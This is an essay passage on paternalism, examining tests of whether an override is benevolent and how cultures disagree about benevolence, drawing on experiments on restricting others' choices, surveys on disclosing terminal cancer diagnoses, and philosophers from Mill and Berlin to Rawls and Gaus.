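Suppose a woman on a riverbank sees a man pull a walker off a bridge. At first, she can't tell whether he is a rescuer or a robber. To find out, she can ask the man why he did it, compare what happened to the walker with what would have happened on the bridge, or ask the walker whether he is glad and whether he knew the bridge was rotten. Each of these could serve as a test of whether an override is benevolent, but each can mislead her.

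### Asking about the motive

An override is benevolent when the overrider sincerely means to do good, but an observer can't reliably tell whether he does by asking him. A robber who seized someone at the bridge would also say he was worried that it was unsafe.

Before the American Civil War, many defenders of slavery described it as a form of care. George Fitzhugh, a lawyer in Virginia, wrote in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that the enslaved people of the South were "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He argued that the master was something like a father, who fed and housed the old, the sick and the very young, while a factory owner in the North owed nothing to a worker who could no longer work.

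An observer can check Fitzhugh's claim of fatherly care against what slaveholders and their governments did. A father who thinks his daughter is too young to handle money normally teaches her to handle it, whereas several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Owners also paid their own debts by selling children away from their parents. We would expect this conduct from people who wanted labour that stayed obedient, and it is very hard to reconcile with fatherly care.

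An observer can therefore detect a good deal of pretence by asking who profits, and whether the overrider behaves the same way when caring costs him money. These questions work much less well on people who have deceived themselves. Some slaveholders probably believed what Fitzhugh wrote, partly because it was comfortable to believe. A slaveholder who really thought he was keeping people enslaved for their own good would pass the test of motive and still be doing them a terrible wrong.

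Motives are usually mixed, which is why the 2001 commission on armed intervention asked only about a state's *primary* purpose. An observer then has to discover the overrider's motives and rank them, and even the overrider may not know the ranking.

### Comparing the results

Suppose a robber grabs the walker just before the bridge collapses. The robber has saved the walker's life without wishing him well, so a good result shows that an override was beneficent but not that it was benevolent. The beneficence probably matters more to the walker.

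If the bridge is still standing at the end of the afternoon, even this is uncertain. The effect of an override on one person is the difference between how things go for him if somebody overrides him and how they would have gone if nobody had:

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

An observer can see what happens with the override or what happens without it, but never both, so nobody can observe the difference. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. At the bridge, an engineer can get round it fairly well by loading the planks with sandbags that weigh as much as the walker. People who override a smoker or a patient have no similar test.

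They can study groups instead. Suppose doctors give a treatment to 100 patients chosen at random and withhold it from 100 others, and 60 of the treated patients recover but only 40 of the rest. On average the treatment helps. It may have helped 20 people in every 100 and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 60 who would not have recovered without it and harmed 40 who would have. Both possibilities, and anything in between, give 60 recoveries with the treatment and 40 without. So if a doctor forces the treatment on an unwilling patient and he fails to recover, she can say that it was a good bet but not that he would have been no better off without it.

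Successful overrides are especially hard to check because the harm they prevent never appears. If a mother never lets her son climb trees, he won't fall out of one, but an observer can't tell whether he would have fallen if she had let him climb. The observer also can't see the fun he missed.

### Asking whether the person is glad

The walker himself might settle the question. If he thanks the officer, it seems unreasonable for anyone else to object. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a similar "thank you" theory of when doctors may keep a mentally ill person in hospital against his will.

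In a study published in 1999, William Gardner and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients when they were admitted and again some weeks after they left. About half of those who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital later said that they had needed it. But patients who had felt coerced still felt that way, and they didn't become grateful. This suggests that an observer should ask separately whether the person thinks he is better off and whether he thinks the overrider should have overridden him. Bob, who refused the feeding tube, might one day be glad to be alive and still think his doctor had no right to operate.

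The philosopher Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that later consent can justify a paternalistic act. She excluded consent that the interference itself had manufactured, for example by brainwashing. Suppose the God Machine stopped Martin from killing his partner and also made him grateful for it. His gratitude would be sincere, but an observer could infer from it only that the machine was working.

A person's approval of an override is evidence that it helped him only if he would have been less likely to approve had it harmed him. If nine people in ten would say thank you either way, an observer learns nothing from their thanks. If nine in ten would say it after an override that helped them, but only three in ten after one that hurt them, a thank-you triples the odds that the override helped.

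Fear can make approval worthless in this way. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, tells in his *Narrative* (1845) of a Colonel Lloyd, who owned so many people that some of them didn't know him by sight. Lloyd met one of these men on the road and asked him whether the colonel treated him well. The man said no and added that the colonel worked him too hard. A few weeks later Lloyd sold him to a slave trader from Georgia. Douglass says that enslaved people therefore almost always told strangers they were contented and had kind masters. Their answers would have been poor evidence for Fitzhugh, because they reflected how dangerous it was to complain.

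An observer can guard against fear by asking people in private, or after they are free, but it is harder to guard against an override that has really changed what someone wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem about nudges in 2019. Suppose a government nudges hesitant couples toward having children. Those who have them usually love them and can't imagine life without them. If the government had nudged the same couples the other way, many would have grown fond of their free evenings and been glad to have them. Either nudge might then make people better off as judged by themselves, so the government can't use that test to choose between them. Asking the couples beforehand doesn't help much either if, as Paul thinks, nobody can fully know in advance what being a parent will be like for them.

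Ignoring all approval that an override helped to produce would be too strict. A girl may be glad that her parents made her learn to read because she now loves novels. She would not love them otherwise, but her approval still seems to count for something. One reason may be that reading also lets her find out what other people, including opponents, think of compulsory schooling. At its best, schooling makes a child more able to disagree with what was done to her, unlike brainwashing, which makes its victim less able to.

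### Asking whether the person was mistaken

If the observer can establish that the walker thought the bridge was safe and wanted to reach the other side alive, she can judge by his own aims that he was making a mistake. She doesn't need the officer's word, the sandbags or the walker's thanks. This is the best of the tests when the mistake is about a plain matter of fact. An observer can also use it to identify an officer who is merely enforcing his own tastes, since he can't name anything the walker was wrong about.

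The test becomes dangerous when the person doesn't recognise the mistake even after hearing all the facts. Fitzhugh thought enslaved people were free "in some sense" although they were plainly trying to escape. Isaiah Berlin explained where such reasoning leads in his 1958 Oxford lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*.

A man who gambles away his wages may feel that a craving has overcome him and that his sensible side is his real self. Someone else then claims to know what this real self wants, perhaps better than the gambler does. Berlin observed that people may go on to see the real self as something larger than the man, such as his church or nation. At that point an official can force him to do something he loudly objects to and claim that nobody is forcing him, because his real self wants it.

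Berlin allowed that coercing people for a good they are too blind to see may sometimes benefit them. He objected to the further claim that if something is good for a man, he must secretly have chosen it, so making him do it isn't coercion. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it confuses what someone would choose if he were different with what he does choose. The abbot who makes the monk leave the monastery may be right that the monk would want to go if he knew more, but the abbot should still admit that he is overriding him.

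Charles Taylor replied to Berlin in 1979 that people can be wrong about what they most want, for instance when driven by spite or irrational fear. He thought we could admit this without letting officials correct them. That seems true, and his position can be combined with Berlin's. A person may be mistaken about his own aims, but anyone who claims he is needs evidence other than his refusal to accept the override.

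In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in New Orleans, claimed to have discovered a disease that made enslaved people run away, which he named drapetomania. Running away is about the clearest sign that a person rejects the life imposed on him. Cartwright treated it as a symptom, so nothing an enslaved person did could count against the claim that he was better off enslaved. To avoid this, an overrider should have to say in advance what would convince him that the other person is not mistaken. Mill's officer, who stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge, can easily do so. He would accept that he was wrong about the man if the man said he knew the bridge was unsafe and explained why he had to cross.

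### The chooser inside

Behavioural economists seem to offer a more scientific way to find people's mistakes. *The Paternalistic Turn in Behavioral Law and Economics*, a critique of their approach, identifies "true preferences" as their fundamental standard for public policy. They ask what a person would choose with complete information, full attention and perfect self-control, and treat departures from those choices as errors, like the ones on which Conly bases her case for bans.

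Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that nobody has shown that people have settled preferences underneath their errors. Suppose a student takes fruit or cake depending on which one the cafeteria manager puts at eye level. Economists who want to know what he truly prefers have to imagine a second chooser inside him, who never makes errors and whose preferences would come out if his psychology stopped interfering. But experiments show only that choices like his depend on the display. Even if he had perfect attention and self-control, he might feel more like having cake when it was in front of him, and he has no false belief about either food for anyone to correct.

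The same assumption appears in the standard formula for present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. Economists often write the value of a series of payments as

U = u(x₀) + β[δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …]

where x₀ is what the person gets now, x₁ is what she gets one period later, and u measures how much she values it. The number δ, which is slightly below one, makes each further period of waiting count a little against a payment. The number β, also below one, makes everything that isn't immediate count for less.

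Let δ be 1 and β be 0.7, and suppose Claire values each additional euro equally. She can have €10 today or €12 next week. She takes the €10, because the €12 is worth only 0.7 × 12 = €8.40 to her now. But if the choice is between €10 next week and €12 the week after, she compares €7 with €8.40 and decides to wait. The formula describes both choices equally well, so we can't tell from it whether taking the money today is a mistake. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) points out that a common interpretation treats δ as a person's true preferences and β as a bias. On that view, Claire's patient choice reflects what she truly prefers, and a planner may hold her to it. Yet Claire might explain that she wants the money today so she can take a friend to dinner before he moves abroad.

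The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that economists can correct for people's mistakes without believing that everyone has a perfectly rational inner self. This reply works well when someone has the facts wrong. The walker can be mistaken about the bridge whether or not he has such a self, and a smoker who thinks she is less likely than other smokers to get cancer can check the figures. The reply is weaker in Claire's case. If she had asked her bank to lock her savings away, or had told her sister that she always regrets spending money early, an observer would have evidence that she herself regards her impatience as a fault. Without such evidence, an overrider who sides with the patient Claire may just be expressing his own view of patience.

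### People who removed other people's options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels tested whether people do this, in an experiment at the University of Cologne in 2018 that the *American Economic Review* published in 2021. They had 303 participants decide which options a stranger would be able to choose from. One menu looked like this:

| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
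| Middle | €2 | €12 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

The participants could remove one or two of the stranger's three options or leave them all, and they had no money at stake. They could also send him a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion. Removing an option also could not spare him a struggle with temptation, because he ranked all three without knowing which were available and then received the available option he had ranked highest.

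Participants removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. About 38 per cent never removed an option. The largest group, 45 per cent, removed options only in ways that forced the stranger to be more patient. They wrote messages such as "Patience is a virtue", and one explained afterwards that he wanted to protect the stranger from himself.

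Most of these people seem to have meant well. When they had restricted the options, they said the smaller set was better for the stranger 65 per cent of the time and worse 26 per cent of the time. When the economists let them raise another stranger's pay by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86 per cent did so, and they removed the least patient option as often as everybody else. To find out how much participants thought the restriction was worth to the stranger, the economists also had them choose between giving him the full set and giving him the smaller set with slightly higher or lower pay. For restrictions that participants had chosen themselves, these choices also suggested that they thought they were helping him, but the results were too noisy to prove much.

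If participants had been trying to correct present bias, they should have restricted strangers less when every payment was delayed by a week, since none was then immediate. When choosing for themselves, participants were more patient with the delay, taking about 31 cents less in early payment, and they expected strangers to be more patient too. But they restricted strangers at least as much as before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience whatever its cause.

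In one part of the experiment, participants learned how the stranger described himself, and they imposed more patience on an impatient person who often regretted his decisions than on one who was happy being impatient. When they didn't know what he was like, they had to guess, and someone might guess from her own case in two ways. An abbot who has always regretted staying in the monastery might push the monk out so that he doesn't make the same mistake, which the economists call mistakes-projective paternalism. An abbot who loves the monastery might keep the monk in because he assumes it is the best life for the monk too, which they call ideals-projective paternalism.

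These two explanations make opposite predictions. The more patient participants imposed more patience and were more convinced that it helped. If people were projecting their mistakes, the more impatient ones would have imposed more. The economists had recorded participants' own choices online several days earlier, using differently designed questions, to keep them from trying to look consistent. Outside the laboratory games, people who drank less were likewise keener on raising a neighbouring country's alcohol tax.

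Participants also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they themselves did. Patient participants imposed much stricter restrictions than impatient ones, but because of this assumption, both groups expected to affect about the same number of people. A patient participant who removed the €4 option may have thought he was preventing a rare lapse, when he was overriding a choice that many people wanted to make.

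### Informing a stranger or deciding for him

The Cologne participants had to guess what a stranger wanted, but Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) told participants this in *Free to Fail?*, which *The Economic Journal* will publish, according to Björn Bartling's University of Zurich page. The researchers ran two experiments with over 14,000 Americans from the general population, whom they called spectators. Each spectator made one decision about a stranger, and the researchers carried out one in five of these decisions.

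The stranger was about to choose between a safe payment of $4 and a gamble that paid $10 or nothing with equal chances. He preferred the gamble because he had the odds wrong. The researchers told the spectators this, and that he would prefer the $4 if he knew the real odds. Some spectators could tell him the odds and let him choose. Others could take the gamble away and give him the $4. Both interventions would leave him with the $4.

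In the first experiment, with 8,004 spectators, about 86 per cent of those who could inform the stranger did. Of those who could only decide for him, 33.5 per cent did so if he had miscalculated the odds and 30 per cent if someone had given him false information. Because the result for the stranger was the same either way, the gap of 55 percentage points must come from how spectators felt about deciding for him rather than informing him.

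The second experiment, with 6,033 new spectators, included a third group who had to give the stranger either the $4 or the gamble, with no way of letting him choose. This was meant to show which one they thought was better for him. The results were:

- 35.4 per cent would take the gamble away.
- 69.8 per cent gave him the $4 when they had to pick for him.
- 82.5 per cent would tell him the odds.

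From these figures, Bartling and colleagues estimated how many Americans hold each of two views. A welfarist cares only about how well off the stranger ends up, and will use either kind of intervention if she thinks it helps. A libertarian paternalist wants him to get what he would prefer but won't take away his choice. Welfarists make up 52.9 per cent, counting the 35.4 per cent who took the gamble away and the 17.5 per cent who wouldn't tell him the odds, on the assumption that this second group thought the gamble was better for him. Another 34.4 per cent (69.8 − 35.4) count as libertarian paternalists, because they would pick the $4 for him but wouldn't remove the gamble. The remaining 12.7 per cent fit neither description, since they would tell him the odds even though they thought the gamble was better for him.

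The estimates depend on how spectators are classified, because each spectator faced only one of the three decisions and so none revealed her whole position. Someone who withheld the odds because she dislikes meddling, or because she wasn't paying much attention, would count as a welfarist. The 17.5 per cent figure is therefore the least certain of these estimates. The difference between informing and deciding is much more certain, since it appeared in both experiments and in every subgroup.

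The experiment also shows why results are a poor guide to whether an override was right. A spectator who took the gamble away gave the stranger what he would have wanted, but half the time the gamble would have paid $10 and left him $6 richer than he was without it.

### How far to trust a sincere overrider

Three in ten of the spectators who had to choose for the stranger gave him the gamble, although the researchers had told them that he would prefer the $4 if he knew the odds. They may have reasoned that the gamble pays $5 on average. But people who liked taking risks were the least likely to give him the safe $4, so some were probably going by their own tastes, as the participants in Cologne did.

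An overrider's sincerity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the woman on the riverbank could prove that a man meant well, she would know that he was no robber, but not whether he had acted on what the other person wanted or on what he would have wanted in that person's place. He might not know either. In Cologne, the people who imposed the strictest limits were also the most confident that limits were good for others, so an observer shouldn't take confidence as a sign that someone has looked carefully.

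Around 62 per cent of the Cologne participants removed an option at least once, while only a third of the Americans removed the gamble. These results don't show that most people are eager to control others, and the two rates are hard to compare because the groups faced different situations. The Americans made one decision about risk, while the Cologne participants made many about patience. Cologne participants could also advise a stranger and imagine him ignoring the advice, whereas Americans who chose to inform the stranger knew that it would work. A proper comparison would give the same people both choices, with some chance that the advice would fail.

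The experiments suggest better questions for an observer to ask than whether the overrider meant well. One is what the overrider would choose for himself. If an abbot who loves monastic life makes a monk leave the monastery, he at least isn't imposing his own preference, but if he makes the monk stay, his sincerity is only weak evidence of benevolence. The observer can also ask whether the overrider told the other person what he knew before using force, since most people seem to think he should have, and what he knew about this particular person beyond what he assumes about everyone.

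The observer should ask voters the same questions. *Free to choose or free to lose*, a study of opinion in Denmark and nine Western democracies, found that people targeted by paternalism oppose it more than others do. Smokers who oppose a tobacco tax may be defending a habit they would like to break. But non-smokers who support the tax give up nothing, and they may be as sincere as the patient participants in Cologne.

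Projecting one's own wishes onto someone else is mostly harmless in the bridge case, because the officer doesn't want to drown and the walker probably doesn't either. It causes harm when people want different things and the overrider doesn't realise how much their wishes differ.

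## Disagreement between populations about what is benevolent

Mrs Han is 78 and moved from Korea to Los Angeles twelve years ago. Her cancer has spread and cannot be cured. Her eldest son asks the doctor not to tell her, because he wants to hear the bad news himself, choose her treatment and let her enjoy the months she has left. The doctor thinks hiding a fatal illness from a patient wrongs her, while the son thinks telling her would be cruel.

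Whether either of them would override Mrs Han depends on what she has chosen. If she has asked the doctor for the truth, hiding it overrides her. If she has told her son to deal with the doctors and spare her the details, a doctor who tells her anyway overrides her. If she has said nothing, there is no choice to override, but the doctor can still do her good or harm.

### What older Americans thought

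Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, put a similar case to 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should say and who should decide whether to use machines that would briefly prolong the patient's life.

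| Group | Tell the patient it is cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90 per cent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57 per cent) and 45 per cent of Mexican Americans also wanted the family to decide about the machines.

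Opinion also varied within the groups. Among Korean Americans over 80, only 25 per cent would tell the patient the diagnosis, compared with 52 per cent of younger Korean Americans. Among European Americans, 52 per cent of Jewish respondents would tell the patient that death was likely, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. Slightly more than half of all Korean American respondents would not tell the patient the diagnosis, so a doctor who followed the same policy with every Korean American patient would go against the opinion of about half the group, whichever policy it was. The interviewers also asked about an imaginary patient, and respondents who would keep the truth from that patient may want it for themselves.

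Later evidence from Korean Americans is thin and mixed. *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness* (2009) covered 26 volunteers aged 65 or over in New York City. Only nine thought doctors should not discuss death with patients, but 15 thought it best to avoid talking about serious illness and dying before they happen.

### Facts, what is good for her, and who decides

Suppose the doctor convinces the son that telling his mother would not make her more depressed or shorten her life. If he then agrees to tell her, they disagreed only about facts. If he still refuses because he thinks a peaceful last few months are worth more than knowing, they disagree about what is good for her. If he admits that she would be better off knowing but insists that the family should decide when she hears it, they disagree about who has the authority to decide.

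All three disagreements occur in real cases. According to Stanford Geriatrics' *Delivery of Care*, some Koreans believe that talking about death can bring it on, and many believe that a patient who learns she is dying will lose the will to live. Researchers can test these claims because they are about what happens to patients. In a 2008 American study of advanced cancer, Alexi Wright and colleagues found that patients who had discussed the end of life with their doctors were no more depressed or worried than those who had not. This is some evidence against the son's view, but doctors may have had these conversations mainly with patients who wanted them.

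The facts can also differ from place to place. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a comparison of American and Japanese doctors who treat children with cancer. About 63 per cent of the Japanese doctors feared that a family would face stigma and isolation if the community found out, compared with 7 per cent of the Americans. Both groups may have been right about their own communities, in which case a Japanese doctor could be more secretive than an American one without disagreeing with her about ethics.

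Disagreement about a patient's good is harder to resolve. A hedonist could approve of the comforting placebo Schweitzer gave the dying chief in the film, while someone who thinks a person should bring her own life to a close could not. Patients, as well as families, sometimes hide the truth out of kindness. *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences of people*, a systematic review, includes interviews with 24 Latina cancer patients in the United States, who worried about burdening their relatives with knowledge of how ill they were.

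People can also separate what a patient should know from who should decide. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life* treats these as two of the three main ways care for dying patients varies between cultures. In the Los Angeles survey, 47 per cent of Korean Americans would tell the patient the diagnosis but only 28 per cent would let the patient decide, so at least 19 per cent thought the patient should know and somebody else should decide. The same subtraction gives at least 22 per cent for European Americans. Mexican Americans who spoke more English and spent more time with English speakers were more willing to tell the patient the diagnosis (83 per cent against 60), but no more willing to let the patient decide.

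If the doctor proves to Mrs Han's son that telling Mrs Han the truth won't shorten her life, that may settle only the easiest part of their dispute.

### Agreement that benevolence matters

Most people in most countries say they value meaning well. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in 63 nations rated 56 values as guiding principles in their own lives, and grouped most of these values into ten types. Benevolence came first and power last in the average of 13 samples that were representative, or nearly so, of a country or region. Schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54 also put benevolence first on average.

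Exceptions included all the black African samples and students in Fiji and the Philippines, who put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to independent thought and choice. None of the 13 main samples represented black Africans, because the South African one consisted of white employees in Midrand. The average therefore probably overstates somewhat how much populations agree.

Schwartz defines benevolence narrowly, as concern for the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent personal contact. Concern for everybody, including strangers, is a separate type called universalism, which scored a little lower (4.42 against 4.72 in the main samples). Schwartz and Bardi suggest that groups most need cooperation among their own members, and that concern for outsiders might even weaken a group in wartime. A soldier who fires on protesters to keep his comrades safe may therefore rank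 benevolence as high as anyone does, even though he and the protesters disagree about who is owed it.

Even within a family, the ranking doesn't show which benevolent values each person puts first. Schwartz and Bardi measured benevolence by averaging the ratings of five values: helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. A doctor who puts honesty first and a son who puts loyalty first could easily get the same score.

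### Approval of nudges and restrictions

People who rank values in the same order may still disagree about what a government should do to promote them. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, asked about 1,000 people in each of eight countries whether they approved of 15 policies, most of them nudges that promoted health or protected the environment. The countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea.

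Majorities in most of the countries approved of most of the policies. Japan was the main exception, with the lowest approval of any country for 13 of the 15 policies. People in China and South Korea approved of almost everything, including a tax return that would donate their money to charity unless they objected. Majorities in most of the other countries rejected that policy.

Two of the policies were not really nudges. One would have cinemas show messages against smoking and overeating too briefly for anyone to notice. Majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved, but majorities in Canada, Japan and Russia did not. The other would stop public canteens from serving meat one day a week, and it had majority support everywhere except Japan.

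Sunstein and colleagues suspect that trust in government explains much of the difference between countries, but admit they can't prove it. Their own evidence fits this explanation poorly. Danes trust their government a great deal, yet an earlier survey found them less supportive of nudges than most Europeans. South Koreans approved of nearly every policy, even though they were holding mass protests against a president accused of corruption during the survey. In China, some respondents may have expressed approval because they were afraid to object, even though the survey was anonymous.

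Country also accounted for little of the variation in people's answers, only about 2 per cent for approval of information campaigns and about 12 per cent for approval of default rules. Yes-or-no answers are noisy, so some of the remaining variation may mean little, but much of it must be disagreement between people in the same country. This makes it risky to talk about what "the Japanese" or "the Chinese" consider benevolent.

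In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues directly measured how willing people are to restrict one another, which none of the evidence above does. Their survey experiment covered about 60,000 people in 58 countries. What appears to be the study's registration, *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World*, defines an intervention as hard if it limits freedom and soft if it doesn't. People around the world preferred soft interventions to hard ones, as Americans did in the experiments with the gamble. But the strength of these preferences varied widely between and within countries, and was related to economic development.

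### Does each population have its own standard?

A relativist would say that the doctor and the son can both be right. On this view, an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral code, and different populations have different codes. Telling Mrs Han would be wrong by one code and right by another, and there is no fact about which code is correct.

Telling a patient the truth can be kind in one family and cruel in another. This gives relativism some support, but non-relativists can explain it just as well. A doctor who follows the single rule of telling patients as much as they want to know will speak frankly with one patient and tactfully stay silent with another.

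The main difficulty is deciding which population's code applies. Mrs Han is Korean, American, elderly and perhaps Buddhist, and Korean Americans in Blackhall and colleagues' survey split almost evenly on whether a patient should be told the diagnosis. Codes also change over time. In 1961, 90 per cent of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients that they had cancer, but by 1979, 97 per cent had a policy of telling them. If the doctors' own code settled the matter, hiding the diagnosis would have been right in 1961 and wrong in 1979, and a patient who complained in 1961 would have been mistaken.

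Relativism does not require tolerance, though people are often drawn to it because they think it does. If a population's code requires its members to convert their neighbours by force, a relativist has to say that members who do so act rightly by their own code. The relativist can also say that they act wrongly by their neighbours' code, but they never accepted that code.

More careful relativists, such as the philosopher David Wong, hold that some moral codes are inadequate because any morality has to enable people to live and work together. This requirement would exclude a code that permitted random murder, but it wouldn't settle Mrs Han's case, because families and hospitals can function well under either rule.

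### Holding that one side is wrong

The doctor might instead say that the son is mistaken, however many people agree with him. This isn't arrogant in itself, since slavery was wrong even when millions of people approved of it. Disagreement also doesn't show that there is no right answer, since people disagree about what causes cancer too.

But the son can say the same about the doctor, and whoever has more power will then act on their own view. Mill warned against the logic of persecutors, who say "that we may persecute others because we are right" while others may not persecute us because they are wrong. Even if the doctor is right about honesty, she needs a separate argument that she is entitled to impose it on a family that disagrees.

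Mill's exception to his own principle shows how easily people skip this step. *On Liberty* says that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided it aims to improve them and actually does. Mill thought that liberty applies only once people can improve through free and equal discussion. Until then, the best they could hope for was to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one.

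Mill worked in London for the East India Company, which governed much of India, from 1823 until 1858, the year before *On Liberty* appeared. In 1823 the Company's government in Calcutta required newspapers to have a licence, which it could withdraw. Rammohun Roy, a Bengali reformer who edited a newspaper in Persian, petitioned against the rule with several others. They argued that the rulers of so large an empire were bound to make mistakes and needed a free press to learn of them. Mill argued much the same in his chapter on free speech. Roy was clearly capable of free and equal discussion, but the government did not want to have one with him. The court in Calcutta and the king's council in London both rejected the petition, and Roy closed his newspaper in protest.

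Mill's exception is a very incomplete standard for overriding. It applies when a people is not yet ready for liberty, but Mill doesn't say what evidence would show this. In practice those in power decide, and nobody reviews their decision. The ruled can't, because under the exception they are presumed unfit to judge. An Indian who objected to British rule could be told that his objection only showed how much he needed it. Samuel Cartwright used the same reasoning when he diagnosed runaway slaves with a disease.

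Mill compared the peoples he called barbarians to children and, to his credit, required a despot to improve them rather than profit from them. Almost everyone accepts that parents may rule small children without their consent. But children grow up, and most parents want them to, whereas a ruler who enjoys power has an incentive to conclude that his subjects aren't ready to govern themselves.

Mill resisted the same reasoning elsewhere in *On Liberty*. A writer had proposed a "civilizade" to stop the Mormons in Utah from practising polygamy. Mill detested polygamy, but replied that no community has a right to force another to be civilised, at least while the victims of a bad law don't ask for outside help and anyone unhappy with it is free to leave. He recommended sending missionaries instead. If he had applied this reasoning to India, he would have had to ask whether Indians wanted the East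 India Company there.

### A shared minimum

A more modest proposal is to enforce only what everyone already accepts. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American philosopher Michael Walzer recalled watching people march in Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant and would happily have marched with them, although he might have disagreed with them about how to run a health service. Walzer thought that people everywhere share a "thin" morality, which forbids such things as murder, torture and tyranny, within the more detailed, "thick" moralities of particular societies. He would let outsiders use force, at most, to defend the thin one. The four crimes that governments agreed on in 2005 are a thin morality in this sense.

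There is some evidence that such a minimum exists. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a study in 2019 of what anthropologists had written about 60 societies. They looked for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed things fairly
- respecting other people's property

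"Is It Good to Cooperate?" (Curry et al., 2019) found 962 moral judgments of cooperative behaviour in ethnographic records from 60 societies. In 961 of them, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

This is impressive, but most of what people argue about lies outside the minimum. Mrs Han's son is helping his family, and the doctor could say that she is too. Several of the seven rules concern how people treat their own side, so every society in the study could admire bravery and loyalty while raiding its neighbours. People can also agree that something is good without agreeing to enforce it. Most people think favours should be returned, but few would want the police to enforce that.

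The larger problem is that the values everyone shares may forbid too little. For most of history, many societies accepted slavery and let husbands beat their wives. An outsider who enforced only shared values could not have stopped either practice. If he could ask the slaves and the wives, he might find that their societies had never agreed on these practices. But someone would still have to decide whose opinions count as the society's.

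### Rules that everyone could accept

Supporters of public justification hold that coercion must rest on reasons that each person subject to it could accept. The philosopher John Rawls applied this to the basic laws of a democracy in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Catholics, Muslims and atheists might all support freedom of worship, each for their own reasons, and could then use it to settle their disputes without first agreeing about God.

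Gerald Gaus developed a stricter version in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). Suppose a hospital is choosing a rule about fatal diagnoses. Everyone ranks the possible rules, and also ranks having no rule at all. If anyone has good reason, by her own values, to rank a rule below having no rule, the hospital may not impose it. The doctor and the son might rank the options like this, from best to worst:

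- *Doctor*: ask the patient what she wants to know; always tell the patient; no rule; let the family decide.
- *Son*: let the family decide; ask the patient what she wants to know; no rule; always tell the patient.

The son's ranking rules out always telling the patient, and the doctor's rules out letting the family decide, which leaves only asking the patient. Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and make decisions, or would rather leave such matters to their families. They add that forcing independence on a patient who doesn't want it may be just another way of saying that the doctor knows best.

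But the son may object that if a doctor asks Mrs Han whether she would like to hear her test results, she will guess that they are bad. The doctor could avoid this by asking every patient before the tests, though more than half of the volunteers in New York thought it best not to discuss serious illness in advance. If the son would rather have no rule than have the doctor ask, there is no rule that both of them would accept.

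Gaus answers that nobody may then impose a rule, and people are free to do as they think best. This works well for many disputes. If no rule about eating pork is acceptable to everyone, each person can decide what to eat. It works badly in the hospital. The doctor knows the diagnosis and must either tell Mrs Han or not, so without a rule, the person with the information decides.

The father who beats his son will not accept a rule against it either. Gaus would not let him veto the rule merely by objecting, because what counts is what he would have reason to accept if he thought it through. Rawls considers only what reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens are willing to live with others on fair terms. Without some limit on whose objections count, the worst person in a society could block any law. The danger is that the people who set the limit will decide that their opponents'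 objections don't count.

The same difficulty arises between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that liberal peoples should tolerate nonliberal peoples that are "decent", meaning roughly that they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. He would allow force against the rest only in grave cases. This is much better than Mill's exception, because it states what a people must do to be left alone, and others can check whether it does. But Rawls works out the terms among liberal peoples, and only then asks whether decent peoples would accept them.

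### Weighing moral views by their probability

The doctor may simply be unsure who is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that she should then treat moral views somewhat as a gambler treats horses. She gives each view a probability, scores each option by how good it is according to that view, and chooses the option with the highest expected score:

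expected score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first view is correct and s₁ is the option's score on that view. Suppose she assigns a probability of 70 per cent to a view centred on the patient and 30 per cent to one centred on the family.

| Option | Patient-centred view (0.7) | Family-centred view (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Mrs Han | 8 | −10 | 2.6 |
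| Tell only her son | −10 | 10 | −4.0 |
| Ask Mrs Han first | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |

She should ask first, because asking is very good on one view and tolerable on the other. Unlike simply holding that the son is mistaken, this method gives her a reason to take him seriously even though she thinks he is probably wrong.

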